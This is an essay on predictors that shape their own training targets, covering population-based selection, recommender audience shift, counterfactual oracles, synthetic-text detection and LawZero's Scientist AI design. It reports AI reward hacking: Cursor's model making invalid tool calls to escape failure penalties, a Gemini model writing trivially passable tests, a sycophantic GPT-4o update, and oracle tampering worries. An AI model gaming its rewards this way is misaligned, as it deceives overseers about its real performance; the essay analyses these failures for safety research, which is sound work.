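Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. It runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If there are more learners than steps between one comparison and the next, no learner returns to the same copy in that time.

With swapping, a learner that cooperates gives up 0.5, but another learner receives the resulting gain of 1. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so cooperating lowers a learner's rank. In both small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, and it prevented all the Q-learning failures. However, with ten learners and copying after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. This may be because the next learner to arrive in a small population is often a copy of the last one, so the benefit goes to the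 same parameters.

### A simulated news site

The largest experiment simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article they will click and puts that article at the top. Users of that type then become more interested in the article's topic, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interests them. Krueger and colleagues built in both effects, so every recommender shifts its audience to some extent. The experiment tests whether comparing recommenders increases the shift.

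The experiment compared populations of 20 recommenders with and without copying, using 20 matched random starts. The copying procedure selected recommenders by accuracy every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster with copying, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

A more accurate recommender might shift its audience more even without copying, so the researchers also compared the amount of shift at equal accuracy. Recommenders trained with copying caused less shift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the opportunity to shift their audience. The comparison doesn't completely separate skill from influence, because an audience that has shrunk to one type is easier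 to predict. The overall pattern also depended on simulation settings in which user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests.

Context swapping did not work here. It mainly slowed learning when there was no copying, and it had no significant effect on the shift when there was. In the small tests, the honest answer is the same in every copy of the environment, but the audiences of different recommenders grow apart, so a recommender moved to another audience has not learned those users' interests.

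### Selection as an outer loop

In all the population experiments, gradient updates fit each learner to its current data in an inner loop. An outer loop compares the learners using scores that already include the effects of their earlier outputs. This makes the procedure consequence-dependent even though the loss is unchanged, as happened when the agency compared two published forecasters. LawZero's ban therefore also covers the choice among saved versions.

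The same can happen when models train on data that they helped to produce. Suppose a developer runs two assistants for separate groups of users, trains each on its own group's conversations, and keeps the one that better predicts its users' next messages. The average log loss on an ordinary message is 40. One assistant ends its answers with three suggested replies, and its users choose one of them 60% of the time. If they choose each suggestion equally often, and their other messages are as hard to predict as before, the average loss falls to about 17. The developer would then keep that assistant, although it is no better at predicting the messages users write themselves.

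Its advantage depends on keeping the two groups apart. If the developer pooled all the conversations, trained both assistants on the pool and tested both on later messages from it, the suggested replies would make prediction easier for both. This would remove much of the relative advantage, as context swapping does. A public web corpus is also shared, so a model that makes web text more predictable helps its competitors too. But a developer who compares a new model's loss on this year's web text with its predecessor's loss on last year's may credit the new training recipe with an improvement that earlier models caused by making the web more predictable.

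### Choosing models by their results after release

Developers choose models by how they perform after release. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For every model update or promising change to the training recipe, they randomly assign users to the new or current version, typically with 10% of traffic each. They then compare the two groups' engagement over a week, measuring how regularly people use the product and how much its active users do.

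Nie and colleagues tested the training data and the loss in the same way. When they trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones, engagement among active users was 10.6% higher. They switched to a different reinforcement learning loss because it did better in these tests. Engagement is the stated goal, so the incentive to influence users is easy to see. Engagement can rise because the conversations are better or because users have formed a habit, and the model scores higher in either case.

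Live tests can reveal failures that offline scores miss. Before release, a reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users, but in the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

Live scores can also favour the wrong model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, so the live test wasn't the only cause. The update didn't need to change anyone's tastes over time to score well, since people can enjoy flattery immediately.

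Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, uses results from after release directly in its gradient updates. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses to a coding model into rewards and releases a new checkpoint, or saved version, as often as every five hours. The pipeline originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Of all these cases, this is the closest to a learner making its own targets easier, because the model's outputs determined which examples were used for training. Cursor fixed the problem by treating invalid calls as failures.

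Developers sometimes want a model to avoid hard cases. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified reward for Cursor's code-completion model: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for making no suggestion. Under this reward, the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training with a more complicated reward of this kind, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This is useful to programmers, but the rate rose partly because the model chose easier cases.

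Users can also act as the outer loop by choosing which outputs to publish. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that retraining only on outputs that pass a filter is a special case of reinforcement learning. The researchers simulated five generations with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the number of planning problems it solved roughly tripled in two domains and grew fivefold in a third. A program checked the plans against fixed rules, so the simulation was not consequence-dependent. The researchers worry that, after a real release, users' choices would serve as a reward that nobody wrote down and might conflict with safety training.

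Developers' use of live results to select models, training methods and data is therefore documented. We can only infer from the toy environments that such selection favours models that gradually make their users easier to predict or please. In pretraining, choosing a data mixture or a successor model by its score on text that earlier candidates had influenced would carry the same risk, but this is also an inference, because the experiments of Krueger and colleagues did not involve language models or web corpora.

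### Later tests on language models

No one appears to have published a run of either small test on a language model, or a full independent replication of the original results. The tests are difficult to adapt because they evaluate training procedures rather than finished models. A chatbot that cooperated after reading the payoff table might only be imitating what people have written about the prisoner's dilemma. A closer adaptation would fine-tune several copies of a language model on immediate rewards alone, with and without selection between the copies.

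The closest later experiment is in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step programming tasks. The model first wrote test cases, earning a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program, and the reward for this step depended partly on its own test cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which counts the later reward when training the first step, taught the model to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

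Their alternative, MONA, trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The resulting model had a lower measured reward but did much better on the held-back tests. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, MONA hides the incentive to write easy tests that ordinary training reveals. The experiment did not include an outer loop that compared models.

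Language models can also enter feedback loops without further training. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) study models whose outputs change the world and so affect what the models read and write next, sometimes with harmful side effects. This is a separate problem because it doesn't involve selection between trained models.

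MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging each step without using its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues found that if approval depends on what happened after a step, strategies that game the reward over several steps can return, even though each update remains short-sighted. By the logic of population-based training, a developer could also bring these strategies back by training several MONA models and keeping the one with the best long-run results.

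## Withholding, dating and labelling data to keep targets independent

To keep a predictor from influencing its own training targets, a developer can withhold some of the predictor's outputs until the outcomes are known, train only on data older than the predictor, or record which data came from models. Withholding suits forecasts, whose outcomes can be checked one at a time. Dates and labels are more useful for large collections of text.

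### Training only on answers that nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, meaning an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Such a system could still affect the world by choosing answers for their effect on the reader. To remove the incentive, they have a random process occasionally hide an answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. In every other episode the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. If F is the quantity in question and o the answer, the reward is

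I × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule and I is 1 in a hidden episode and 0 otherwise. Nobody reads o when I = 1, so F cannot depend on it, and the best answer is the expected value of F in hidden episodes.

In the petrol example, assume that drivers in a hidden week behave as they do when the agency publishes 0. The stations then run dry with probability 0.2, and training on hidden weeks leads to a forecast of 0.2. Publishing a false forecast to make shortages more predictable no longer helps, because published weeks aren't used for training. But when the agency publishes 0.2, the stations run dry with probability 0.3. The forecast is the correct probability of a shortage when nobody hears a forecast, which is probably not what drivers want to know when they read it.

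Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published prediction, the companies earn between 0 and 25. If a prediction is published, the company instead earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. When a network that is perfect on hidden predictions publishes a prediction of x, the company earns 1.3x, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if all the companies come up equally often.

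The 0.2 is more useful to an official deciding whether to send extra tankers, who needs to know the risk before anyone acts, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that warnings about future risks ought to make themselves false. A driver needs the stable 0.4, which remains true after it is published. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) seeks forecasts of this second kind, looking for prediction rules that shape outcomes and still give valid forecasts.

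In medicine, a risk score can settle at a value that is the wrong guide to treatment. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, by Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the assessed risk, the score might settle at 30%. That would be accurate, but it would lead doctors to give milder treatment than an untreated risk of 50% warrants.

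Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design publishes every answer but only allows answers from a short list of safe ones. It suits questions where publishing an answer does not change which listed answer is best. The agency's yes-or-no announcements don't meet this condition, because a reassurance is the better guess if the agency publishes nothing, but a published warning is more likely to come true than a published reassurance.

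### The cost of hidden episodes

A frequency estimated from n hidden weeks has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/n), or 0.4/√n, so reducing it to 0.02 takes 400 hidden weeks. If the agency hides 1% of weeks, it will need 40,000 weeks, or about 770 years, to collect that many. With a thousand similar cities that don't affect one another, it would need 40 weeks. Using only a hidden 1% of episodes makes the standard error ten times as large as it would be if all of them could be used.

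Withholding predictions also prevents people from using them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out this trade-off for ASPRE, a score that doctors use to decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Refitting the score to recent patients can be disastrous. In a deliberately exaggerated example, a group of women has a 60% risk under ordinary care, and giving them all aspirin cuts it to 2%. A refitted score would rate them as low-risk, doctors would stop paying them special attention, and their risk might rise to 70%.

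The researchers instead propose withholding the score from some women, whose doctors would treat them according to best practice without it, and refitting the score using only those women's data. For a population with 400,000 pregnancies in five years, they estimate that the best size for this group is about 12,700, or 3.2%. The estimated risk is 2.354% in the group and 2.034% for everyone else. That implies about 41 extra cases from withholding the score and about 1,240 cases prevented by using it for the other women. The estimates rest on published statistics and synthetic data because the researchers did not have the original patient records. They also warn against substituting women who received a score but no treatment, because doctors had a reason not to treat those women, which makes them unlikely to be typical.

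The version in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this drawback by hiding answers only in the system's model of the world. Its answers are then only as good as the model's predictions of what would happen if nobody read them.

### How close this is to ordinary supervised learning

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that a counterfactual oracle is ordinary supervised learning in which the answers do not influence the labels, training continues after deployment, and training episodes are selected at random. Paul Christiano, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, likewise thinks the analysis applies more or less directly to the supervised systems people are likely to build.

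Developers usually collect labelled data, train a model and deploy it, after which the data gradually become out of date. Randomly selecting training cases during deployment keeps the data current. Because the selection happens after the model has answered, the model can't behave differently on training cases. Christiano concludes that a model that does well on training cases must do well on the others. This holds for how the model answers, but its published answers may not match events, because people react to them. Weather forecasting doesn't need hidden episodes, in which the forecast is withheld, because publishing a forecast doesn't affect tomorrow's rain. Retraining on the results of published petrol forecasts is also supervised learning, but the labels aren't independent of the forecasts.

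In the comments, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the loss, so a sufficiently capable oracle might tamper with it. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't optimise for tampering. The remaining worry is inner alignment, which concerns whether training produces a model that pursues what training rewards or one that behaves the same way but pursues something else. Wei Dai came to agree that hidden episodes cannot settle which kind of model training has produced. A model that minimises its true error and one that minimises the recorded error behave identically until one of them has a chance to tamper.

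Other comments concerned the training algorithm. Evan Hubinger pointed to population-based training as a risk, and Ofer imagined an algorithm that scrambles a model's parameters after each failure and leaves them unchanged after each success. In the long run, the surviving model would be one that brings about its own later successes. Ofer later accepted that this argument does not apply to gradient descent, but thought it might still apply to evolutionary algorithms.

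### How influence leaks into hidden episodes

Even when the agency hides this week's forecast, forecasts it published earlier can affect this week's outcome. For example, a high forecast may leave drivers with full tanks for a fortnight. Fitting a forecaster to that outcome still only adjusts it to match what happened. But if the agency compared several forecasters by their scores on hidden weeks, it could choose one whose published forecasts had made those weeks more predictable.

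Other predictors are a larger leak. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second. Suppose two agencies use the same method, each hides a random 1% of its forecasts, and drivers react to the average of whatever they see. When one agency hides its forecast, the other still publishes 99% of the time, so both forecasts settle where

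θ = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.99θ,

which gives θ ≈ 0.396. This is almost the stable forecast of 0.4 that they would have reached without hiding anything. A reply to Wei Dai's post raises this problem for rival stock-market oracles and suggests that their owners would have to share a random number generator. If both agencies hid the same weeks, they would learn 0.2.

This leak is extreme for language models. Even if one developer kept some of its model's outputs off the web, the next crawl would still collect other models' outputs.

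### Estimating the influence of past predictions

If the agency knew how much its forecasts affected shortages, it could subtract the effect and learn from every week. But it may not be able to work this out from its ordinary records. Once the forecast has settled at 0.4, every entry has the same forecast, and 40% of the weeks are dry. The agency can't tell from these records whether its forecasts have any effect.

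Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this. If each prediction is a fixed function of a case's features, the data alone are not enough to separate the effect of the prediction from the direct effect of the features. Suppose an outcome equals 0.2x + 0.5ŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ the prediction. If ŷ is always 0.4x, the outcome is always 0.4x. The data would look the same if the feature's direct effect were 0.4x and the prediction had no effect.

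A difference in shape can sometimes separate the direct effect of x from the effect of the prediction. If ŷ is 0.4x² instead, the outcome is 0.2x + 0.2x², and anyone who knows that the direct effect of x is linear can attribute the x² term to the prediction. That attribution is wrong if x² also affects the outcome directly. Sharp cut-offs also help. For example, a lender can compare applicants just above and just below the score at which it raises interest rates, although the result may not hold for applicants far from the cut-off. All of these methods require a record of the predictions, which many datasets lack.

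Randomising the predictions requires fewer assumptions. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a little random noise to each prediction before a live system uses it. If later predictions vary with the noise, there must be a feedback loop, because nothing else connects them. They piloted the method on a model used in a search engine. The estimate is more precise when the added noise is larger relative to the natural variation, but *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that more noise also makes the published predictions worse.

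The same idea works for outcomes. Suppose the agency publishes 0.4 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and fits a straight line to the results. It then needs about 10,000 weeks to estimate the shortage rate at a forecast of 0 with a standard error of 0.02, compared with 40,000 weeks when it hides 1% of forecasts. The line also gives the stable forecast, so the agency can answer both the official and the driver. However, most of the published forecasts lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so the estimate at 0 is wrong if drivers respond differently to lower forecasts.

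A developer may only want to know whether there is any influence at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign one of two predictions to each case at random and compare the outcomes. If the event has probability α₀ after one prediction and α₁ after the other, and s is their sum, they estimate that each group needs

N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²)

cases for a test at the 5% significance level. Publishing forecasts of 0 and 1 would make the stations run dry with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7, so eight weeks of each would do. For forecasts of 0.35 and 0.45, the agency would need about 740 weeks of each. Even these numbers are optimistic. They make the average test result equal to the threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many cases.

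Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items on the page at random. They treated placement as the prediction and clicks as the outcome. Using all the data, they found an effect for men's clothing but not for women's. With samples of 100,000, the test detected the men's effect only 52% of the time, because the effect was tiny and clicks were rare. The test can also miss influence that raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others.

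Ordinary drift detectors cannot distinguish changes caused by a model's predictions from other changes in the data. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, address this by assigning predictions in a checkerboard pattern that flips at regular intervals, then checking whether the data change with the flips. In simulations where predictions had no influence, the method still reported influence in up to 20% of runs, despite a nominal significance level of 1%.

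### Corpora frozen before a model existed

Text that a crawler saved before a model existed cannot contain that model's outputs, or anyone's reactions to them. A date cut-off therefore closes every route from output to target at once, including indirect ones such as people picking up a chatbot's favourite phrases. It also makes model comparisons safer, because no candidate can have made the old text easier to predict. (Developers who keep reusing the same test text can still overfit to it.)

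The date has to be reliable. Most web pages carry no date, and authors can revise those that do, but an archive's record of when it saved a copy is enough if the copy has not changed since. A reliable date rules out the influence of later models only. A corpus that ends in October 2022 predates ChatGPT, but it still includes machine translations, automated spam and the effects of older predictors such as credit scores.

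The main drawback is that the data become outdated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues simulated a medical score that was never updated. It performed worse as the population changed, though refitting it to treated patients gave much worse results. In the petrol example, if the risk of a shortage without a forecast rises from 0.2 to 0.3, a forecast based on old records is 0.1 too low. Retraining on weeks when a forecast was published would lead to a forecast of 0.6, twice the risk without a forecast.

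A language model trained on a frozen corpus also lacks information about later events. Its developer can add newer material from trusted sources, but then has to know where that material came from.

### Watermarks, provenance records and detectors

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer adds during generation. In one common design, the model uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two random halves at each step, then slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of ordinary writing, there would be about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 140 is almost six standard deviations above average, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the method works poorly on short or highly predictable text, rewording weakens the pattern, and people who run open-weight models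 themselves can leave the watermark out.

Provenance standards such as C2PA attach a cryptographically signed record of how a file was made and edited. This works best for images and video. The record is lost when someone copies a paragraph into a web page, and a missing record is not evidence of who wrote the text.

Developers have to rely on detectors for unmarked text. If a third of pages contain machine text, deleting everything flagged by Visokay and colleagues' main detector (72% sensitivity, 4.5% false positives) would lower that share to about 13%. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the lasting error grows with the square of the synthetic share, so this would remove about 85% of that error. The improvement is worthwhile, but the targets would still be far from independent. The 85% estimate assumes that the missed pages are no worse than the ones the detector catches.

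In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) try to screen whole collections of text before training, without knowing which models wrote them. Their score combines the variety of the vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much each document's predictability varies across three small language models. It measures how far these statistics differ from those of text known to predate widespread use of language models. The method therefore depends on knowing when the reference text was written, and cannot work where no old text of the right kind exists.

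The evidence for it is limited. On 36 tiny collections built from a handful of sentences, the score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share of artificial text, but vocabulary variety alone reached 0.97. In another test, a random machine-written document scored above a random human one 82–96% of the time, depending on the generator. Each comparison used only 12 documents of each kind and two random seeds. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean documents flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic ones. A better-calibrated threshold reduced this to about 4%, though these documents were made from templates rather than taken from real archives.

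Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the score with existing detectors, test text from models trained on other models' outputs, include any language except English, or show that cleaning a corpus helps the model trained on it. In their one test of cleaning, the artificial text had not harmed the model's recall of eight invented facts, so there was no loss to reverse. Deleting three quarters of the corpus removed some of the facts, and recall fell from 100% to 75% in one version and from 88% to 63% in the other. The researchers also worry that such filters would wrongly remove plain-language material and the work of non-native speakers, both already scarce in training data.

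### Deleting model text or recording its source

Deleting model-generated text or recording its source prevents a predictor from treating its own outputs as observations. But if the petrol agency deletes its forecasts from the records, a predictor trained on those records cannot learn how often the forecasts are wrong, or what drivers do when they believe them.

A web corpus without model text would misrepresent what people read, what they respond to and how AI systems behave. If someone posts a chatbot's bad medical advice on a forum and a doctor corrects it, deleting the advice removes what the doctor was responding to. Keeping the advice with its source attached, as LawZero proposes to do for all statements, would preserve the exchange without presenting the advice as fact. Labelling still requires accurate detection, because a mislabelled output misleads the predictor just as a missed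 deletion does.

Deleting model outputs from the training data also doesn't remove their influence on outcomes. If a published forecast causes panic buying, the week of shortages that follows is a real observation, and no filter for machine-written text would remove it. Estimating how much of the shortage the forecast caused requires a record of what the agency published that week, which a developer who deletes all model outputs would no longer have.

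## The Scientist AI proposal to train on a fixed dataset

Scientist AI, a design from the nonprofit LawZero, combines a frozen dataset with a record of who said what. Its central component is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, and whose training does not depend on what people do with the estimate. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for training such a predictor and prove several results about one that meets them. Their paper reports no experiments and specifies the training objective and data pipeline only as lists of requirements, so it describes a design that nobody has yet tested as a whole.

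The design most directly addresses a single training run. A predictor used for years would need several runs, and by the second, its own answers would have affected some of the training data.

### The target and the records

A query asks how probable a statement y is in a context x. For example, y might be that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The target is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

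where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a dataset of n records. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that state how each fact depends on others, and it favours short programs. Once the prior and the dataset are fixed, every query with a possible context has exactly one correct answer. The posterior can still be wrong about the world if the data are scarce or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues call it honest because the effects of giving an answer appear nowhere in the formula.

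The dataset records almost all text as communication acts, meaning who said what, where and when. One of the paper's examples records that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ asserted in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. Even a greeting, which is neither true nor false, can be recorded as a true statement that a particular person uttered it.

Most claims therefore enter the dataset without any indication of whether they are true, and the predictor has to infer their truth as a hidden cause of what people wrote. Suppose the prior probability that a compound is toxic is 0.2, and a certain author would call it toxic with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. After a record that the author called it toxic, the posterior probability is

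0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.

If the pipeline had entered the claim itself as a fact, the probability would be 1. A user can also ask separately whether the compound is toxic and whether this author would say so. A language model trained on raw text learns mainly to answer the second question.

### Released answers as interventions

Publishing an answer can change what happens, so the design has separate variables for the predictor's answer and the answer the system releases. A query can set the released answer with do(). In the petrol example, the probability of a shortage is 0.2 if the agency releases nothing, 0.3 under do(release 0.2) and 0.4 under do(release 0.4). Each of these questions has a single correct answer given the data, so the predictor cannot choose between answers even though forecasts influence drivers. Setting the released answer changes only the predictions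 about later events, because an intervention gives no evidence about the usual causes of a release.

A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for a value that the predictor would still give after that value is released, which here is the performatively stable forecast of 0.4. In the bank-run example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all qualify, and choosing between them means choosing how likely a bank run will be. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm, which would give 0.1. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the answer that commits least about the future, which would presumably be 0.6. They also describe accurately answering such what-if questions about releasing a forecast as an open problem.

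The scaffold also includes a guardrail, which compares the predicted probability of some harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it does not, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction.

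The scaffold may consider consequences, but Bengio and colleagues bar training from depending on them, whether they are observed, predicted or merely desired. No gradient may pass back into the predictor through a released answer. LawZero compares the danger to a Brazil player who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match.

The ban on predicted effects matters because training could reward a predictor for steering events even if it had no contact with the world. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk about the design, gives two conditions. The first is that the predictor and the world do not interact in both directions during training, and the second rules out anticipated interaction. For example, a predictor trained to reduce its expected future errors might learn to give biased answers that lead engineers to provide more computing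 power.

The paper offers one way to build these restrictions into the objective:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Q_past contains the predictor's answers about the recorded data and their causes, and Q_future contains its answers about later events. The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves a value unchanged but makes it count as a constant when gradients are computed.

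Suppose the data give one theory a probability of a = 0.6. Rain tomorrow has a 90% chance under that theory and a 30% chance under its rival, so the correct forecast is 0.3 + 0.6a = 0.66. If the predictor currently forecasts f = 0.9, a squared loss for the future part is (f − 0.3 − 0.6a)². Ordinary gradient descent on this loss would lower f but also raise a, so a mistaken forecast would change a belief about the past. The stop-gradient holds a fixed, so this loss changes only f. Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out whether this construction meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

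### Reshuffling the future

The formal definition starts from a list of all possible worlds, each a complete history with a prior probability. A reshuffle σ is a reversible rearrangement of this list that moves each world to the place of a world with the same past and preserves the prior probability of every event. The past consists of the dataset and anything that could have caused a record in it. The answers released after the run belong to the future.

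For a statement x, write σx for the statement that is true in exactly the worlds to which σ moves the x-worlds. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every reshuffle and every query. A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives a predictor and its reshuffled version the same loss. A training process is consequence-invariant if reshuffling the predictor before and after an update leaves the probability of that update unchanged.

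In the next two tosses of a coin, for example, heads then tails is exactly as likely as tails then heads, whatever the coin's bias. A reshuffle can therefore swap the two orders, so an invariant predictor must give them equal probability. But if the coin usually lands heads, no reshuffle can swap heads with tails, so invariance doesn't constrain the probability the predictor gives to heads.

The posterior always has this property. Bengio and colleagues prove it as follows, with D for the dataset:

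1. By Bayes' rule, Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).
2. D lies in the past, which σ leaves alone, so D and σD are the same event. Replace D with σD.
3. The numerator is now the prior probability of the reshuffled event σ(y and x and D). Reshuffling preserves prior probabilities, so this equals P₀(y and x and D).
4. In the same way, the denominator equals P₀(x and D).
5. The ratio is therefore P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D), which is Pₙ(y | x).

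Invariance doesn't imply accuracy, since a predictor that answered 0.5 to everything would be invariant. Not every predictor reached while training towards the posterior would be invariant, because a half-trained network makes lopsided errors. The paper therefore requires the objective and the training process to be invariant, and concedes that this would be hard to certify from a system's behaviour.

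### A random walk that follows its forecasts

An example in the paper shows what the invariance can prevent. A marker starts at 0 on a line and takes one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system releases a probability that the step will be to the right. The marker then steps right with that probability, except that the probability can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4. (The paper prints the relevant inequality the wrong way round, which would contradict its own statement that forecasts in this range come true.)

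Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is correct once released, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. A predictor could forecast 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. This would draw the marker to +5, and the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated throughout.

Now consider a reshuffle that mirrors the whole future, swapping left and right in the random numbers that decide the steps and in the released forecasts. It preserves the prior if the prior treats all released forecasts as equally likely. For a marker at position z, the invariance then requires

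Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

The predictor that aims for +5 breaks this rule because its forecasts at 3 and −3 should add up to 1, but it forecasts 3/4 at both.

One of the two limits the paper states is that the mirror doesn't prevent steering towards a point it leaves in place. A predictor that always pushes the marker back to 0 forecasts 1/4 at 3 and 3/4 at −3, which satisfies the rule. A predictor that always pushes the marker outwards also satisfies it. Away from 0, both make the next step easier to predict, with an average log loss of 0.56 compared with 0.69 for even odds. The symmetry alone therefore doesn't rule out a predictor that makes its own future data easier to predict.

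The protection is also limited by how many reshuffles exist and whether the system's queries can express the events they exchange. In this small world, a reshuffle that mirrored only one step would also be allowed, and it would force the forecast for that step to 1/2. The real world may have few symmetries this clean, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many there would be.

The conclusion also depends on the prior. If the prior assigned probability 1 to the released forecasts drawing the marker to +5, the posterior would too, and by the proof above it would be consequence-invariant.

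### Statements generated during a run

Even with a fixed dataset, training includes material that the predictor generates itself. A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help to answer a query, and the predictor samples their truth values. For example, when a record shows that an author called a compound toxic, the Explainer must propose that the compound is toxic. It might also propose that a competitor paid the author. Training then adjusts the predictor's probabilities for these statements, although no record shows whether they are true.

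Consistency between the predictor's answers cannot determine those probabilities. Let A be the statement that the compound is toxic and B the statement that the author called it toxic. Coherent answers must satisfy

Q(B) = Q(A)Q(B | A) + [1 − Q(A)]Q(B | not A).

All three rows below do.

| Q(A) | Q(B given A) | Q(B given not A) | Q(B) | Q(A given B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
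| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.08 |

Any probabilities for the four combinations of true and false are consistent if they add up to 1. An objective that penalised only contradictions would be zero for every such assignment, so it would lack the required unique minimum. The dataset has to supply the fact that the author made the claim, and the prior has to supply how common toxic compounds are and how reliable authors tend to be. Given these, the only answer is 0.43. Adding other records, such as laboratory measurements, would then change it.

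If training instead treated the sampled truth values as observations of A, it would reproduce whatever value Q(A) already had, as happened when all the petrol records came from the agency's own forecast. Sampled statements are safe if they determine only which questions the predictor is trained on, while the prior and the records determine the right answers, much as a frozen model did for Hu and colleagues' posterior sampler.

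An earlier version of the design, from 2025, relied more on generated data. A world model learned theories from observations, and an inference machine learned to answer questions, possibly using only examples that the world model simulated. This use of simulation is legitimate because it works out what the theories already imply, as in predictive resampling, and the simulated outcomes do not count as evidence for the theories.

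Errors could still return in one way. To weigh a theory, the system needs the probability that the theory assigns to the observed data, and the 2025 design may use the inference machine to estimate it. Suppose two theories deserve equal weight and put the chance of rain at 0.9 and 0.3, so the right forecast is 0.6. If the inference machine's estimate of this probability for the second theory is half the true value, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3. The simulated examples then show rain 70% of the time, and a forecast of 0.7 matches them perfectly.

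More computing power should reduce the original error, and the 2025 design converges to the right answer in the limit. But checking whether the two components agree would not reveal the error. This loop can cause drift without being consequence-dependent, because no answer has to leave the computer and no step favours an error for its effect on later examples.

### From one run to the next

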